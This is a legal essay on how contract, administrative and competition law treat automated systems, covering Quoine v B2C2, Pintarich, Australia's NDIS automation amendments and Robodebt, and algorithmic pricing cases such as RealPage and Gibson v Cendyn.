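A person who makes a mistake in a contract usually has to perform it anyway. The doctrine of unilateral mistake is an exception for cases where only one party is mistaken, and Singapore has two versions of it. At common law, a contract is void, as though it had never existed, if one party is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knows this. The second version comes from equity, a body of rules that English judges developed to correct harsh results of the common law. It requires only that the other party had constructive knowledge of the mistake, but that party must also have behaved unconscionably, for instance through sharp practice. The contract is then voidable, so a court can set it aside but may decline to if an innocent third party has since bought the goods.

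The leading Singapore case is *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com* (2005). A retailer's website offered a laser printer for S$66 instead of the correct price of S$3,854 (Kelvin Low and Mik, 2019, *Unpicking a Fin(e)tech Mess*). The buyers ordered hundreds. The court found that each of them actually knew the price was wrong. When inferring such knowledge, judges may consider what a reasonable person would have realised. They also treat someone who deliberately shuts his eyes to the obvious as knowing it.

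At common law the mistake must concern what the parties are promising each other. In *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a racehorse trainer agreed to buy new oats, believing they were old. The farmer could hold him to the purchase even if he knew of that belief, but not if he knew the trainer thought the farmer was promising old oats. The rule can be harsh. In 2008 an English court upheld a settlement over a ship's delay even though one side had used the wrong unloading date and the other had noticed and kept quiet.

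### The majority's reasoning

Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon, writing for the majority, thought the court should adapt the existing law in small steps and leave any fundamental redesign to the legislature.

Menon first considered whether there were any contracts at all, since no human had known of the trades when they happened. Singapore's judges answered this from ordinary contract law, without needing a provision like the one in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), the English judge Lord Denning had explained that the owner of an automatic ticket machine makes an offer by holding it out as ready to take money. The customer accepts by putting the money in, and the owner need not know that the customer exists. In *Software Solutions Partners* (2007), insurance brokers entered their customers' details into a program, which applied the insurers'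 criteria, quoted a price and issued the policy. The English High Court held that the insurers had to honour policies they did not yet know about, because they had invited brokers to use the program and promised to accept the results. Menon applied the same reasoning to two programs, so that a contract was formed when one accepted the other's offer.

Quoine asked the court to imagine the traders meeting on the floor of an exchange just before the trades, with all the information then available. Nobody there would have paid 10 bitcoin for an ether without realising that something was wrong. The majority called this "wholly artificial". The traders had chosen to deal through programs, had accepted that they would not know in advance whether or on what terms they would contract, and had not bargained for a right to review the results.

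The court therefore had to find a person whose knowledge it could examine. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input, so the majority looked to the programmer, who had decided what that output would be. Thorley had reached the same conclusion by comparing the program with a kitchen blender. The relevant knowledge for a blender is that of the person who puts in the ingredients and switches it on. But the person who switches on a trading program may have had nothing to do with how it trades, so Thorley looked to whoever wrote it.

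Thorley considered what Boonen knew when he wrote the relevant part of the program. The majority extended the period until each contract was formed and included the knowledge of anyone running the program. If Boonen had heard about the fault on 18 April and left his software running to profit from it, B2C2 could not have relied on his earlier ignorance.

The majority then asked whether Boonen had actual or constructive knowledge, when he wrote the program, that nobody would ever accept its offer except by mistake, and whether he meant to profit from that mistake. They found that he had no such knowledge or intent. He had chosen the fallback price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 in a very abnormal market. He knew that the exchange might run out of orders, but he thought a sale at the fallback price unlikely and had never considered what would happen to customers who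 had borrowed ether. Thorley called the design opportunistic but not sinister. Boonen's email did not help Quoine, because he sent it after the contracts had formed, and he would hardly have been alarmed if he had planned to profit from such a mistake.

Quoine also lost because the majority held that Pulsar and Mr Tomita had made no mistake about a term of the trades. The exchange's software had bought ether for them at the best available price, as its designers intended. Pulsar and Mr Tomita had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, which resembles the trainer's belief that the oats were old. The absence of a mistake about a term was probably enough on its own to defeat the claim at common law, as the majority acknowledged. The majority's account of the programmer's knowledge mattered more to the claim in equity, where it left open whether a mistake has to concern a term.

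The majority also stated its test in two ways that can give different results. Under the first, the programmer must know that *only* a mistaken party would accept his price. A programmer doesn't know this if he expects nine out of ten acceptances at his fallback price to be mistakes and the tenth to come from a trader who urgently needs ether. But a paragraph later, the majority wrote that it is enough if the programmer contemplated, or should have contemplated, that a mistake might arise and designed the program to exploit it. The same programmer could easily be found to have the required knowledge under this version. Both versions require exploitation, which the common law does not require when the parties are human beings. If a buyer sees that the seller has misstated the price and says nothing, his knowledge is enough.

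### Mance's dissent

Jonathan Mance, the fifth judge, agreed that the common law gave Quoine no defence, but would have allowed it to set the trades aside in equity. He asked whether any reasonable trader who knew what was happening could have thought the trades resulted from anything but a gross error. Boonen's email made the answer easy. Boonen had testified that he first considered an error on the exchange or in B2C2's own system, found no sign of one, and then thought that something incredible must have happened in the market. Mance replied that Boonen could not have believed this for more than a second, because B2C2 was connected to fifteen exchanges and could see that nothing of the kind had happened.

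Mance's main criticism was that the majority had ignored the state of the market. If a seller quotes a price per pound when he means per piece, the buyer recognises the mistake because he knows that day's market price. A programmer writing code months earlier cannot make that comparison. In 2016, Boonen could honestly have said that someone might someday pay 10 bitcoin for an ether, but no informed person could have said the same on 19 April 2017, when ether was trading at 0.04 bitcoin everywhere else.

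He also rejected the idea that the traders had accepted whatever their software did. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". Quoine could have protected itself with better conditions of business, but so could most people who rely on the law of mistake. The retailer in the printer case could have reserved a right to check every order, and the court still granted it relief. This seems a good answer to the majority. *Thornton* and *Software Solutions Partners* show that a person can agree in advance to contracts he will not know about, but not that he also agrees to give up every ground for escaping them.

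Quoine's carelessness did not trouble Mance much, since the same thing could have happened if a mouse had eaten through a cable. He was more concerned about third parties. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had already resold just under a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. Nobody argued that the resale should prevent a reversal, but in another case it might. Mance preferred equity to the common law partly because equity can protect people who have bought in good faith.

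Mance's test leaves some uncertainty about how much the imaginary trader knows. Someone who buys a valuable painting cheaply at a flea market can usually keep it if he did not know its value. If the court attributed full knowledge of the art market to a software buyer, a person would lose the painting merely because he had automated the purchase. Mance referred at one point to Boonen "or anyone in his position", which suggests a sensible limit. The imaginary trader would know only what was available to the party and its software, and would draw the conclusions a competent person would draw.

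### Knowing about a mistake that has not happened yet

Low and Mik published their criticism of Thorley's judgment in November 2019, after the appeal hearing but before the decision, and the majority replied to it. The law of mistake depends on what a party knew when the contract formed. A party whose software makes the contract does not know of it then, and so cannot know that the other side is mistaken about it. Read literally, the doctrine could not be applied against anyone who automated, which Low and Mik thought plainly wrong. Moving the inquiry back to the time of programming doesn't solve the problem, because the mistake has not yet happened. Programmers include fallback prices because they cannot foresee everything. Low and Mik also objected that Thorley had confused knowledge with motive, which turned a rule about mistake into a weak form of the rule against deceit.

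The majority replied that it would have been enough if Boonen had a type of mistake in mind, such as one about price, and had designed the program to profit from it. He did not need to foresee that Quoine would mishandle a password change, and it would not matter that the particular mistake came later. The majority added that a court could consider anything he learned before the contract formed.

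This answers the objection for a programmer who sets a trap, but not for one with ordinary motives. Someone who writes a program to search online shops for prices with a missing zero and buy whatever it finds knows enough about those mistakes before he sees them. Low and Mik imagine the printer case with the roles reversed, so that a human makes the mistake and software is on the other side. Suppose a company's program orders any suitable printer under S$1,000, and a seller's clerk types S$66. A human buyer who saw that price would lose the printers, as the buyers in the real case did, but the company would keep them because its programmer was thinking about budgets and had no wish to exploit anyone.

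Low and Mik conclude that the court should have adopted the hypothetical test that Thorley dismissed. They argue that a party that automates gives up its right to know about each contract, but should not escape the consequences of what it would have known. This criticism seems correct. The majority was right that the meeting on the trading floor never happened, but courts regularly impute constructive knowledge, which is also hypothetical.

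### The $9 laptop under the majority's test

The company whose agent accepted an offer of laptops at $9 would probably win under the majority's test. The supplier would first have to show a mistake about a term. If its clerk typed $9 instead of $900, the mistake is about the price, as in the printer case. If its pricing software produced the figure because a data feed had failed, the company could argue that the supplier was mistaken only about whether its systems were working. The supplier could reply that in *Quoine* both sides accepted that the trading programs had operated as intended, whereas a program that drops two zeros has not. It would be odd for the outcome to depend on whether a clerk or a program made the error, since the company sees the same price in either case.

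Suppose next that the buyer uses a simple script that orders from the cheapest supplier below $900. The programmer knows that the script will accept low offers, but most suppliers who sell laptops for less than $900 are not making a mistake. Perhaps he ought to foresee that a script which runs for years will eventually meet a misprint, and that might amount to constructive knowledge. The supplier would still have to show that the programmer meant to take advantage of misprints. Leaving out a minimum price is unlikely to be enough, because B2C2's program would keep trading in a badly distorted market and the court did not consider that unconscionable.

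The supplier would have a stronger case if someone in the purchasing department had seen the $9 offer before the order went out and had let the script continue. It might also succeed if the company had switched off its price alerts because it suspected they would reveal suppliers' errors, since that looks like deliberately shutting its eyes to them. Simply never having thought about alerts is not deliberate blindness.

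Mance's test would easily give the opposite result, because the error was obvious beside other laptops priced at $850. If the laptops were still in the company's warehouse, a court could order their return. Cheong and Zou describe a similar proposal by the legal scholar Vincent Ooi, under which a party bears the risk of its own software's failures unless it would be unreasonable for the other side to exploit an obvious mistake. The optional rule in the 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting also depends on what the other side ought to have known, and none of these rules requires a court to find that a programmer had guilty knowledge.

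### When nobody programmed the response

The company in the laptop example uses a language model as its agent rather than a script, and it is difficult to say who the agent's programmer is. Boonen designed B2C2's software, ran it and was a director of the company, so the court never had to separate those roles. In the laptop example, the engineers who trained the model work for one business, another business may have turned it into a purchasing agent, and the buyer's manager only gave it an instruction.

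There is no obvious reason to treat the engineers' knowledge as the buyer's. *Resolving Wrongs in Algorithmic Contracting* (Cheong and Zou, 2025) reports an argument that when a business selects a commonly available algorithm, the court should focus on what the business itself knew. The majority's reference to "the person running the algorithm" allows for this approach. A court could ask whether the manager told the agent to look for pricing errors, or learned of the $9 offer in time and did nothing. This part of *Quoine* still applies despite the change in technology. It would cover deliberate exploitation, but would not help the supplier if the manager gave an innocent instruction and did not learn of the offer in time.

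The majority confined its reasoning to deterministic programs. Thorley had expected the law to develop further for a computer that could "be said to have a mind of its own". In remarks published by the Singapore Judiciary, Justice Goh suggested that the programmers' state of mind might also determine who is responsible when a deterministic machine-learning system injures someone, but that the logic of *Quoine* may not apply to other systems. Cheong and Zou similarly find the test less problematic for mechanical programs and increasingly hard to apply to machine learning, where the link between a programmer's intentions and the output weakens.

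But determinism is not quite the right dividing line. Tan (2022) points out in *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* that a neural network that stops learning once deployed would in theory always give the same output for the same input, and so is deterministic. Most language models have fixed weights between updates. Their answers vary mainly because the software chooses at random among likely next words, and an operator can turn this randomness off. The $9 purchase could therefore fall within *Quoine* when the randomness is off and outside it when the randomness is on, even though the setting does not change what the company knew about the price.

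Determinism mattered in *Quoine* because it seemed to guarantee that a person had chosen the response. Boonen typed the number 10, and one could ask him why. Tan likewise describes deterministic programs as ones in which each step reflects a programmer's decision, but this is not true of a network with fixed weights. It may respond to a $9 offer the same way every time even though nobody chose that response. A court working backwards from the purchase would find a manager's sentence about laptops and a training process that involved an enormous amount of text, but no decision to accept $9 in either. The majority's method therefore works when a person chose the response, which a program's determinism does not guarantee.

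Cheong and Zou would rely less on the law of mistake and more on unconscionability, which allows courts to refuse to enforce some exploitative bargains. The traditional equitable doctrine still depends on knowledge. In Australia, one party must generally have had a special disadvantage and the other must have known enough about it to exploit it, and in one case the High Court required "a predatory state of mind". Cheong and Zou see more promise in legislation. The Australian Consumer Law can apply to a business's "system of conduct", and American courts applying the Uniform Commercial Code can weigh unfairness in a contract's terms together with unfairness in how the parties made it. The Australian statute would suit a case against a company that designed its agent to harvest pricing errors from thousands of suppliers. It fits the single $9 purchase less well, because nothing about the company's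 system was exploitative until a supplier happened to make a mistake.

### If the agent registers the error

A language model can also classify a price as somebody's mistake, whereas Boonen's program compared numbers but had no means of doing so. Before placing the order, the agent might write in its log that $9 is far below every other quotation and probably an error, but within its instructions.

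Under the majority's test, this log is irrelevant because only what people knew counts. But the reasons for that limit do not obviously apply here. Quoine had argued that the court should treat the software as B2C2's legal agent, and Thorley refused because the software did only what its programmer had told it to do. If a human purchasing clerk had written the same note, the law would ordinarily treat the company as knowing what the clerk knew. Under the functional approach that Chatterjee and Fromer favour, a court could extend that rule to the AI agent without finding that the agent was conscious.

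Seng and Tan (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, oppose treating software as a legal agent. They argue that present systems, however sophisticated, have no true autonomy, and that courts can treat them as instruments of the people who use them. This explains well enough why the company has to pay for laptops its agent ordered. It is less helpful about mistake, because it is not clear why an instrument that extends what a person can do should also extend what he knows. The owner of a thermometer, for example, does not know the temperature until he looks at it.

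Another proposal tries to avoid asking what the agent believed. *Agentic commerce*, a commentary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, describes an argument by a writer named Oliver that a person who sets up an AI program to make contracts is making an open offer to deal on whatever terms the program offers. Oliver prefers this to agency law because, under agency law, the doctrine of unilateral mistake would require deciding what the program believed, which would be difficult, unpredictable and expensive. The open offer explains how the contract forms, but the supplier in the $9 case admits that there was a contract and wants to escape from it. The court therefore still has to decide what the buyer knew, or adopt a rule under which that does not matter.

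Under Mance's test, a court could use the log without deciding what the agent believed or whether the note accurately reported the model's internal processing, which is a difficult technical question. The note would be evidence that the error was apparent from the information available to the buyer's software. If the agent had written nothing, the other quotations at $850 would prove much the same point. A company that lost its bargain only when its agent had recorded a suspicion would have a reason to buy agents that recorded less, but under an objective test it would gain nothing by doing so.

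## Pintarich and whether a computer can make a decision

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia had to determine whether an official letter contained a decision. The judges in *Quoine* could ask the programmer why he had chosen his price, but nobody could explain the key sentence in this letter.

Joseph Pintarich had failed to file four years of tax returns on time. In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office told him he owed $1,156,787.72, of which about $821,000 was tax and $335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to waive all the interest, and the request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart. Celantano and Pintarich discussed it by phone in early December. According to Celantano's note, Pintarich had to pay the tax in full while the office considered the interest. Pintarich remembered hearing that if he paid by February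 it would "all be over and done with", and he asked for this in writing so he could take it to his bank.

Celantano typed some details into a template for bulk letters, and the software generated a letter dated 8 December in the name of a Deputy Commissioner. The office agreed in the letter to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, a "payout figure" that included an estimate of the interest. Celantano did not read the letter before it was sent and could not explain how the sentence about interest had got into it. Pintarich's bank relied on the letter to lend him the money, and he paid on the due date. The office then told him that it was still reviewing the interest. It refused his request in 2015 and waived only a small part of the interest in May 2016.

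Pintarich argued that in December 2014 the office had used its power to waive the interest and could not use it again to reach a less generous result. Both sides accepted that he would win if the office had made a decision on the interest that month.

### The majority's test

Justices Moshinsky and Derrington agreed with Pintarich that, on the letter's natural reading, the lump sum would clear both the tax and the interest. He still lost, because they held that a decision to waive interest requires "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter was an outward expression, but the trial judge had found that nobody had reached any conclusion about the interest. Celantano wrongly believed he had no authority to waive more than $75,000, so he had left the interest for later. He had concluded only that Pintarich could have until the end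 of January to pay.

The majority took this test from *Semunigus* (1999), a refugee case. A tribunal member had signed his decision and handed it to the registry, and the applicant's adviser sent in further submissions later the same day. Justice Finn had to determine whether they came too late. He described a decision as a conclusion that someone reaches by a mental process and then makes final by an overt act. Nobody doubted that the tribunal member had made up his mind, so the only issue was finality. The majority in *Pintarich* acknowledged that the issue before them was different but still applied Finn's description. That seems a weak basis for the test, since Finn had no reason to consider whether there could be a decision without a mental process.

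The majority did accept that the description might not suit every issue. In an earlier case, two organisers had each asked a Western Australian council for permission to hold a polo tournament on the same beach on the same day. The council granted one application, and a court held that it had thereby refused the other, even if no official had considered refusing it. The majority distinguished that case because it concerned whether the disappointed organiser could seek a review. Without that distinction, a government agency might block a challenge to a computer's refusal of a benefit by proving that no official had thought about it.

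### Kerr's dissent

The third judge, Duncan Kerr (not the scholar who criticised the electronic-agent statutes), would have allowed the appeal. He asked whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the outward act as a decision. Celantano had authority to waive the interest, was responsible for dealing with the request, and intended to send a letter. A tax demand from a dog catcher would fail this test, because everyone would see that a dog catcher has no power to issue one.

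Kerr compared Celantano to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with an error and signs it without checking. He also pointed out that a court's order is a decision even if it does not express what the judge intended, and that courts have a special procedure for correcting such slips. These comparisons are effective because neither involves a computer. The law already accepted that an official act could exist even though its author had meant something else, at least until someone corrected it.

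Kerr's wider objection was that Finn's description may be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". Departments already used automated systems for bulk decisions, and people became involved only when someone sought a review. He doubted the majority's expectation that letters like Pintarich's would be rare.

The computer did little in this case beyond filling in a form letter. Celantano, a human official, had considered the file and formed a different view, so the majority could compare the letter with that view. If software handles a claim from start to finish, no official has reached any conclusion, contrary or otherwise. Taken literally, the test implies that such a system never decides anything, whether its outputs are correct or mistaken.

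### Why a contract might have been different

A contract can bind a company even if nobody there was aware of it, so Pintarich might have done better by arguing that the tax office had made him a promise. At the appeal hearing, the judges asked whether he wished to rely on contract or on estoppel, a doctrine that can stop a party from going back on something another person has relied on. When he tried to, the court refused to let him because he had not raised either argument at trial, where the office could have called more evidence. Kerr thought the new arguments had potential merit.

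Neither was certain to succeed. A creditor's promise to accept part of a debt does not normally bind him unless the debtor gives something extra in return. Estoppel fits the facts better, since Pintarich borrowed money because of the letter, but Australian courts have been reluctant to let it stop an official from using a statutory power.

Contract law judges agreement by outward conduct, although "agreement" sounds just as mental as "decision". The idea that only a mind can decide therefore does not easily explain the different treatment. The tax statute gives this explanation some support, because it allows the Commissioner to waive interest only if "satisfied" of certain matters, such as special circumstances that make a waiver fair, and nobody was satisfied of anything when the template produced its sentence about interest. But the majority did not rely on this, and an official who waives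 interest without being satisfied has ordinarily still made a decision, though an invalid one.

The protection of public powers is a better explanation. A merchant whose computer makes a foolish bargain loses his own money, but the Commissioner gives up public revenue and may do so only on grounds that Parliament has approved, so a faulty template should not be able to waive $335,000. But the tax office could have protected the revenue more directly by arguing that the December decision was legally defective. Under the High Court's judgment in *Bhardwaj* (2002), an agency can sometimes disregard a defective decision and make a new one. The office chose not to make this argument, which would have required it to identify a legal error. Under the majority's test, it needed only its own officer's evidence about what he had not been thinking.

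If the court had been deciding who should bear the loss, the result would have been less clear. The tax office chose the template and sent the letter unread, and Kerr pointed out that the bank might be a victim too. On the other hand, on 11 December, seven weeks before Pintarich paid, the office sent a statement showing a total debt of $1,166,902. Kerr thought nothing had alerted Pintarich to a mistake when he received the letter, but a court applying contract law would have had to ask whether the later statement should have done so. The majority conceded that the outcome might seem unfair and did not weigh these facts. Their test protected the revenue here, but it has no particular connection with revenue.

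### Treating the output as an official's decision

Parliament can avoid the problem by deeming, where a statute treats something as true for legal purposes whether or not it is. Section 66 of the Business Names Registration Act 2011, which Kerr cited, already allowed a computer program's decision to be treated as the agency's own. *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026) reports that by 2024 federal Acts contained 46 provisions allowing computers to make decisions. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) advises departments that a system needs express legislative authority to make a decision under a statute. The statute must also name someone with ultimate responsibility, usually by saying that this person is "taken" to have made the decision.

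An Act of August 2026 goes further. It amends the law on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for Australians with disabilities and processes more than 660,000 claims a day. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) explains that the chief executive of the agency running the scheme may arrange for computer programs to act even where the law calls for discretion, an evaluative judgement or "a state of mind being formed". The law then treats the program's action "for all purposes" as the chief executive's.

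The details suggest that Parliament has not decided that computers have states of mind. Before a program can make any such judgement, the chief executive must publish a procedure that lists particular circumstances and the answer that must always follow from them. Software must be able to detect each circumstance objectively, and a human handles any case not on the list. For example, the agency may pay a claim only if the chief executive is "satisfied" that it meets certain requirements, including a time limit. Being satisfied is a state of mind, but a program can check the date to determine whether a claim meets the time limit.

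A person has therefore decided the answer in advance, much as B2C2's programmer did when he entered a price of 10 bitcoin. An AI agent that weighed each claim afresh would not qualify, because nobody would have decided its answers beforehand.

Deeming settles whether there is a decision and whose it is, so nobody can challenge the result merely because no human thought about it. Under the NDIS law, the chief executive must take reasonable steps to ensure that programs do only what the chief executive could lawfully do, but a breach of this duty does not invalidate what the programs have done. A decision may still be invalid for other reasons, and people keep whatever rights of review they would have had against a human decision.

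A law like this would not have helped Pintarich. It covers programs that the chief executive has authorised to take administrative action, and according to the memorandum, software that only sends a notice generally needs no such authority. If a letter generated from a template misreported an NDIS official's decision, a court could still apply the majority's test and find that the official had never made the decision stated in the letter.

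### Reasons, discretion and relevant considerations

When a person is refused funding under a published list of circumstances, the reason is the rule and the fact that triggered it. Reasons are much harder to give when a system learned its responses from data, and the Office of Parliamentary Counsel lists unclear reasons among the risks of automation. Naming the chief executive as the decision-maker identifies who must answer for the refusal, but does not help that person explain it.

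Automation also makes discretion difficult, because an official who has a discretion must ordinarily be willing to depart from a policy when the individual case calls for it, and a program that applies fixed criteria cannot. *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State*, a study of Canadian law, concludes that discretion is never exercised within an algorithm itself, so the organisation around it has to preserve the discretion. The NDIS law does this partly by sending unlisted cases to people, but a claimant may fit the list exactly and still have a good reason for an exception.

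The chief executive can replace a program's decision with a better one. Brennan and colleagues object that the chief executive cannot delegate this power and has no duty to consider requests to use it, which seems a serious weakness in a scheme of this size. They would generally forbid automating discretion unless it clearly benefits the person affected. They also complained that every example in the government's original memorandum involved rejecting claims. The revised memorandum includes an example of automatically approving cheap, routine equipment, which is much easier to defend.

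Keeping a person in the process does not necessarily preserve discretion. Brennan and colleagues describe an aged-care tool, introduced in 2024, whose results human assessors must accept. An assessor who signs off on a result might supply the mental process required under *Pintarich*, but could not have reached a different conclusion.

Officials must also consider whatever the statute makes relevant. Suppose a claimant's file contains a doctor's letter that matters to the claim, but the program reads only the amount and the date. The law treats the refusal as the chief executive's, but it is less clear whether the law also treats the chief executive as having considered the letter. The same problem arose with the $9 laptops, where it was easy to attribute the purchase to the company but hard to attribute knowledge of the mistake. Here a court can resolve the problem fairly simply by asking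 whether the program had any means of taking the letter into account. If it had none, nobody considered the letter.

NDIS law normally bars anyone involved in a decision from reviewing it. Because the law deems every computer decision to be the chief executive's own "for all purposes", the drafters had to add an exception so that the chief executive could review those decisions.

### Reform after Robodebt

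Australians know the dangers of automated government mainly from Robodebt, a debt-recovery scheme that wrongly assessed at least 450,000 people as owing money to the government. It calculated debts by averaging people's annual income across fortnights, which the law did not allow. Deeming would have made an official responsible for each debt, but the debts would still have been unlawful.

A royal commission condemned the scheme in July 2023 and recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation and a body to audit automated decisions. The government accepted that it should consider a framework, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) records a public consultation from November 2024 to January 2025, and the department was still considering the matter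 in August 2025. In July 2026, the government put the Attorney-General in charge of the work, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* says it would require transparency, human oversight and rights of review across federal agencies. *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026) says the government was unlikely to support the bill because it was developing its own safeguards. The parliamentary tracker OPAX, in *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), lists no stage after the day the bill was introduced.

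A narrower reform requires privacy policies to include details of automated decision-making from 10 December 2026 (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Automated Decision Making*, 2025). People will learn that a computer may be involved, but nobody will have to justify a particular result. The NDIS amendments became law on 20 August, so Parliament approved automating official judgements in that scheme before it had enacted the general framework that the royal commission had asked the government to consider three years earlier.

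## Price-setting software and agreement between competitors

Price-fixing requires at least two minds to reach a conclusion together, whereas a decision, in the view of the *Pintarich* majority, requires only one mind to reach a conclusion. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American competition statute of 1890, prohibits every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade, and courts read these words as requiring an agreement. They usually weigh the harm a restraint does to competition against its benefits. But if competitors have agreed to fix prices, courts condemn the agreement without asking about its effects or what the parties hoped to achieve.

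Section 1 does not apply if competitors arrive at the same high price independently. Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. Each owner can read the other's sign and expects the other to match any price cut within the hour, so neither cuts. Lawyers call this conscious parallelism, and drivers may pay as much as if the owners had met and agreed on a price. The legal scholar Donald Turner defended the distinction in 1962, partly on the practical ground that a court can order the owners to stop meeting but can't sensibly order them to ignore each other's signs. Richard Posner, later a federal judge, replied in 1969 that an owner who keeps his price high is in effect making an offer, which his rival accepts by doing the same, but courts have sided with Turner.

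In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), a case about hotel prices, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit listed several descriptions of the agreement that plaintiffs must show, including a "meeting of minds" and a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". Plaintiffs seldom have direct evidence of an agreement, so courts let them rely on inference. Parallel prices alone are not enough; plaintiffs also need what lawyers call plus factors, such as a motive to conspire or conduct that would be irrational for a firm in a competitive market.

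European Union law also prohibits "concerted practices", which the Court of Justice defined in 1972 as coordination that falls short of an agreement but "knowingly substitutes practical cooperation" for the risks of competition. The firms need not promise each other anything, but they must have some direct or indirect contact. Each firm remains free to adapt to what it sees its rivals doing, so the petrol station owners are probably not breaking EU law either.

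### People agree and software carries it out

*United States v. Topkins* (2015) was an easy case because people had completed the offence before the pricing software set any prices. David Topkins worked for an online retailer that sold posters on Amazon's marketplace. He and people at competing sellers agreed on prices for certain posters, and he wrote code that made his company's pricing software follow the agreement. He pleaded guilty and agreed to pay a $20,000 fine.

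*Eturas*, which the Court of Justice decided in 2016, involved much less human agreement. Lithuanian travel agencies sold holidays through a shared booking system. In August 2009 the system's administrator sent them a message through it announcing a 3% cap on online discounts, and then changed the software to apply the cap. An agency could still give a larger discount, but only by taking extra technical steps. Many agencies never replied to the message.

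The court held that sending the message did not by itself prove that an agency knew about it. Other evidence could justify a presumption of knowledge, which the agency could rebut by showing, for example, that it had never opened the message. An agency that knew about the message could be presumed to have taken part unless it publicly distanced itself, reported the plan to the authorities or produced other evidence, such as a record of regularly giving larger discounts.

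The presumption in *Eturas* works because people usually read their business mail. If an AI agent handled an agency's mail, a court would have the same difficulty deciding what the agency knew as it would with the $9 laptop price, which only the buyer's software had processed.

### Competitors with the same software vendor

RealPage licenses software that recommends rents to landlords. According to the US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two RealPage products used confidential data from competing landlords, including new leases and renewal offers. Each landlord had a contract with RealPage but did not need one with any other landlord. Lawyers picture this arrangement as a wheel, with the vendor as the hub and the competitors as the spokes. To prove price-fixing among the competitors, a plaintiff has to show a rim, meaning an agreement among the competitors themselves.

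In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), the Supreme Court found an agreement between competitors without any direct dealings between them. A cinema operator had sent eight film distributors a letter that named all eight as addressees and demanded that they impose minimum ticket prices on other cinemas. Each distributor knew that the others had received the same demand and that the plan depended on their cooperation. The Court held that accepting such an invitation to take part was enough for a conspiracy. As Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025) explains, the federal agencies argue that competitors can accept an invitation in the same way by contracting with a common software provider.

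The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and later added six landlords. It alleged that they had agreed to share sensitive information, and that each landlord had also agreed with RealPage to align its pricing by using the software as designed. The alignment claim relied on the landlords' actual contracts with RealPage. The department also alleged that RealPage and the landlords knew the software was designed to align prices, and had talked about a rising tide lifting all ships. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on its settlement with Willow Bridge, which manages over 240,000 apartments, described landlords as understanding that alignment was the likely effect. But people can understand a likely effect without committing to a common scheme, as the petrol station owners do when they understand that their prices will probably stay aligned.

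The settlements leave this theory largely untested. RealPage's proposed settlement of November 2025 sets terms that a court can apply without finding out what anyone was thinking. The software generally may not use competing landlords' nonpublic data when it recommends a rent. RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data is at least 12 months old and does not come from an active lease. Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation and must choose their own settings for accepting recommendations automatically.

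Renters' own claims also ended in paid settlements, which a federal court in Tennessee has approved, according to Strupp (2026), *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. Other claims continue. Several states told a court in September 2026 that the federal deal did not resolve their case, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. The judge in the District of Columbia's suit has vacated the March 2027 trial date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

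The cases against Yardi, a competing vendor, depended even more clearly on landlords' data. In *Duffy v. Yardi* (2024), a federal court in Seattle allowed renters' claims to proceed. The renters alleged that the software worked only if each landlord shared confidential pricing information, according to Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing*. In *Mach v. Yardi*, a California state court ruled for the defendants before trial because the software did not mix landlords' nonpublic data, according to Skadden's *Algorithmic Pricing Decisions Have Favored Defendants*.

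### Gibson and the Atlantic City case

Two federal appeals courts have now considered hotels that used pricing software from the same vendor, Cendyn, and have reached opposite results.

In the Ninth Circuit's *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), guests sued hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that used Cendyn's pricing software. The hotels had adopted the software at different times between 2004 and about 2014, and Cendyn advertised that clients accepted 90% of its recommendations. A lower court dismissed the claim that the hotels had agreed with each other, and the guests dropped their appeal on that point. They argued instead that the hotels' separate licences for the software had together raised prices.

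The court held that the licences did not restrain trade in hotel rooms. The licences required the hotels to pay for software and Cendyn to supply it, but left each hotel free to set its own rates. The judges compared Cendyn to a market research firm that tells several hotels that their guests like to sleep late. The hotels might all then charge for a late check-out, but they would still want to take customers from each other. It made no difference whether each hotel knew that its rivals used the same software.

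The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* objects that the ruling creates a class of agreements whose reasonableness courts never examine. But *Gibson* is narrower than this suggests. The judges said their analysis might change if Cendyn had shared each hotel's confidential information, and they left open whether a firm restrains trade by giving a third party binding power over its prices. That open question could matter a great deal for companies that let AI agents set their prices.

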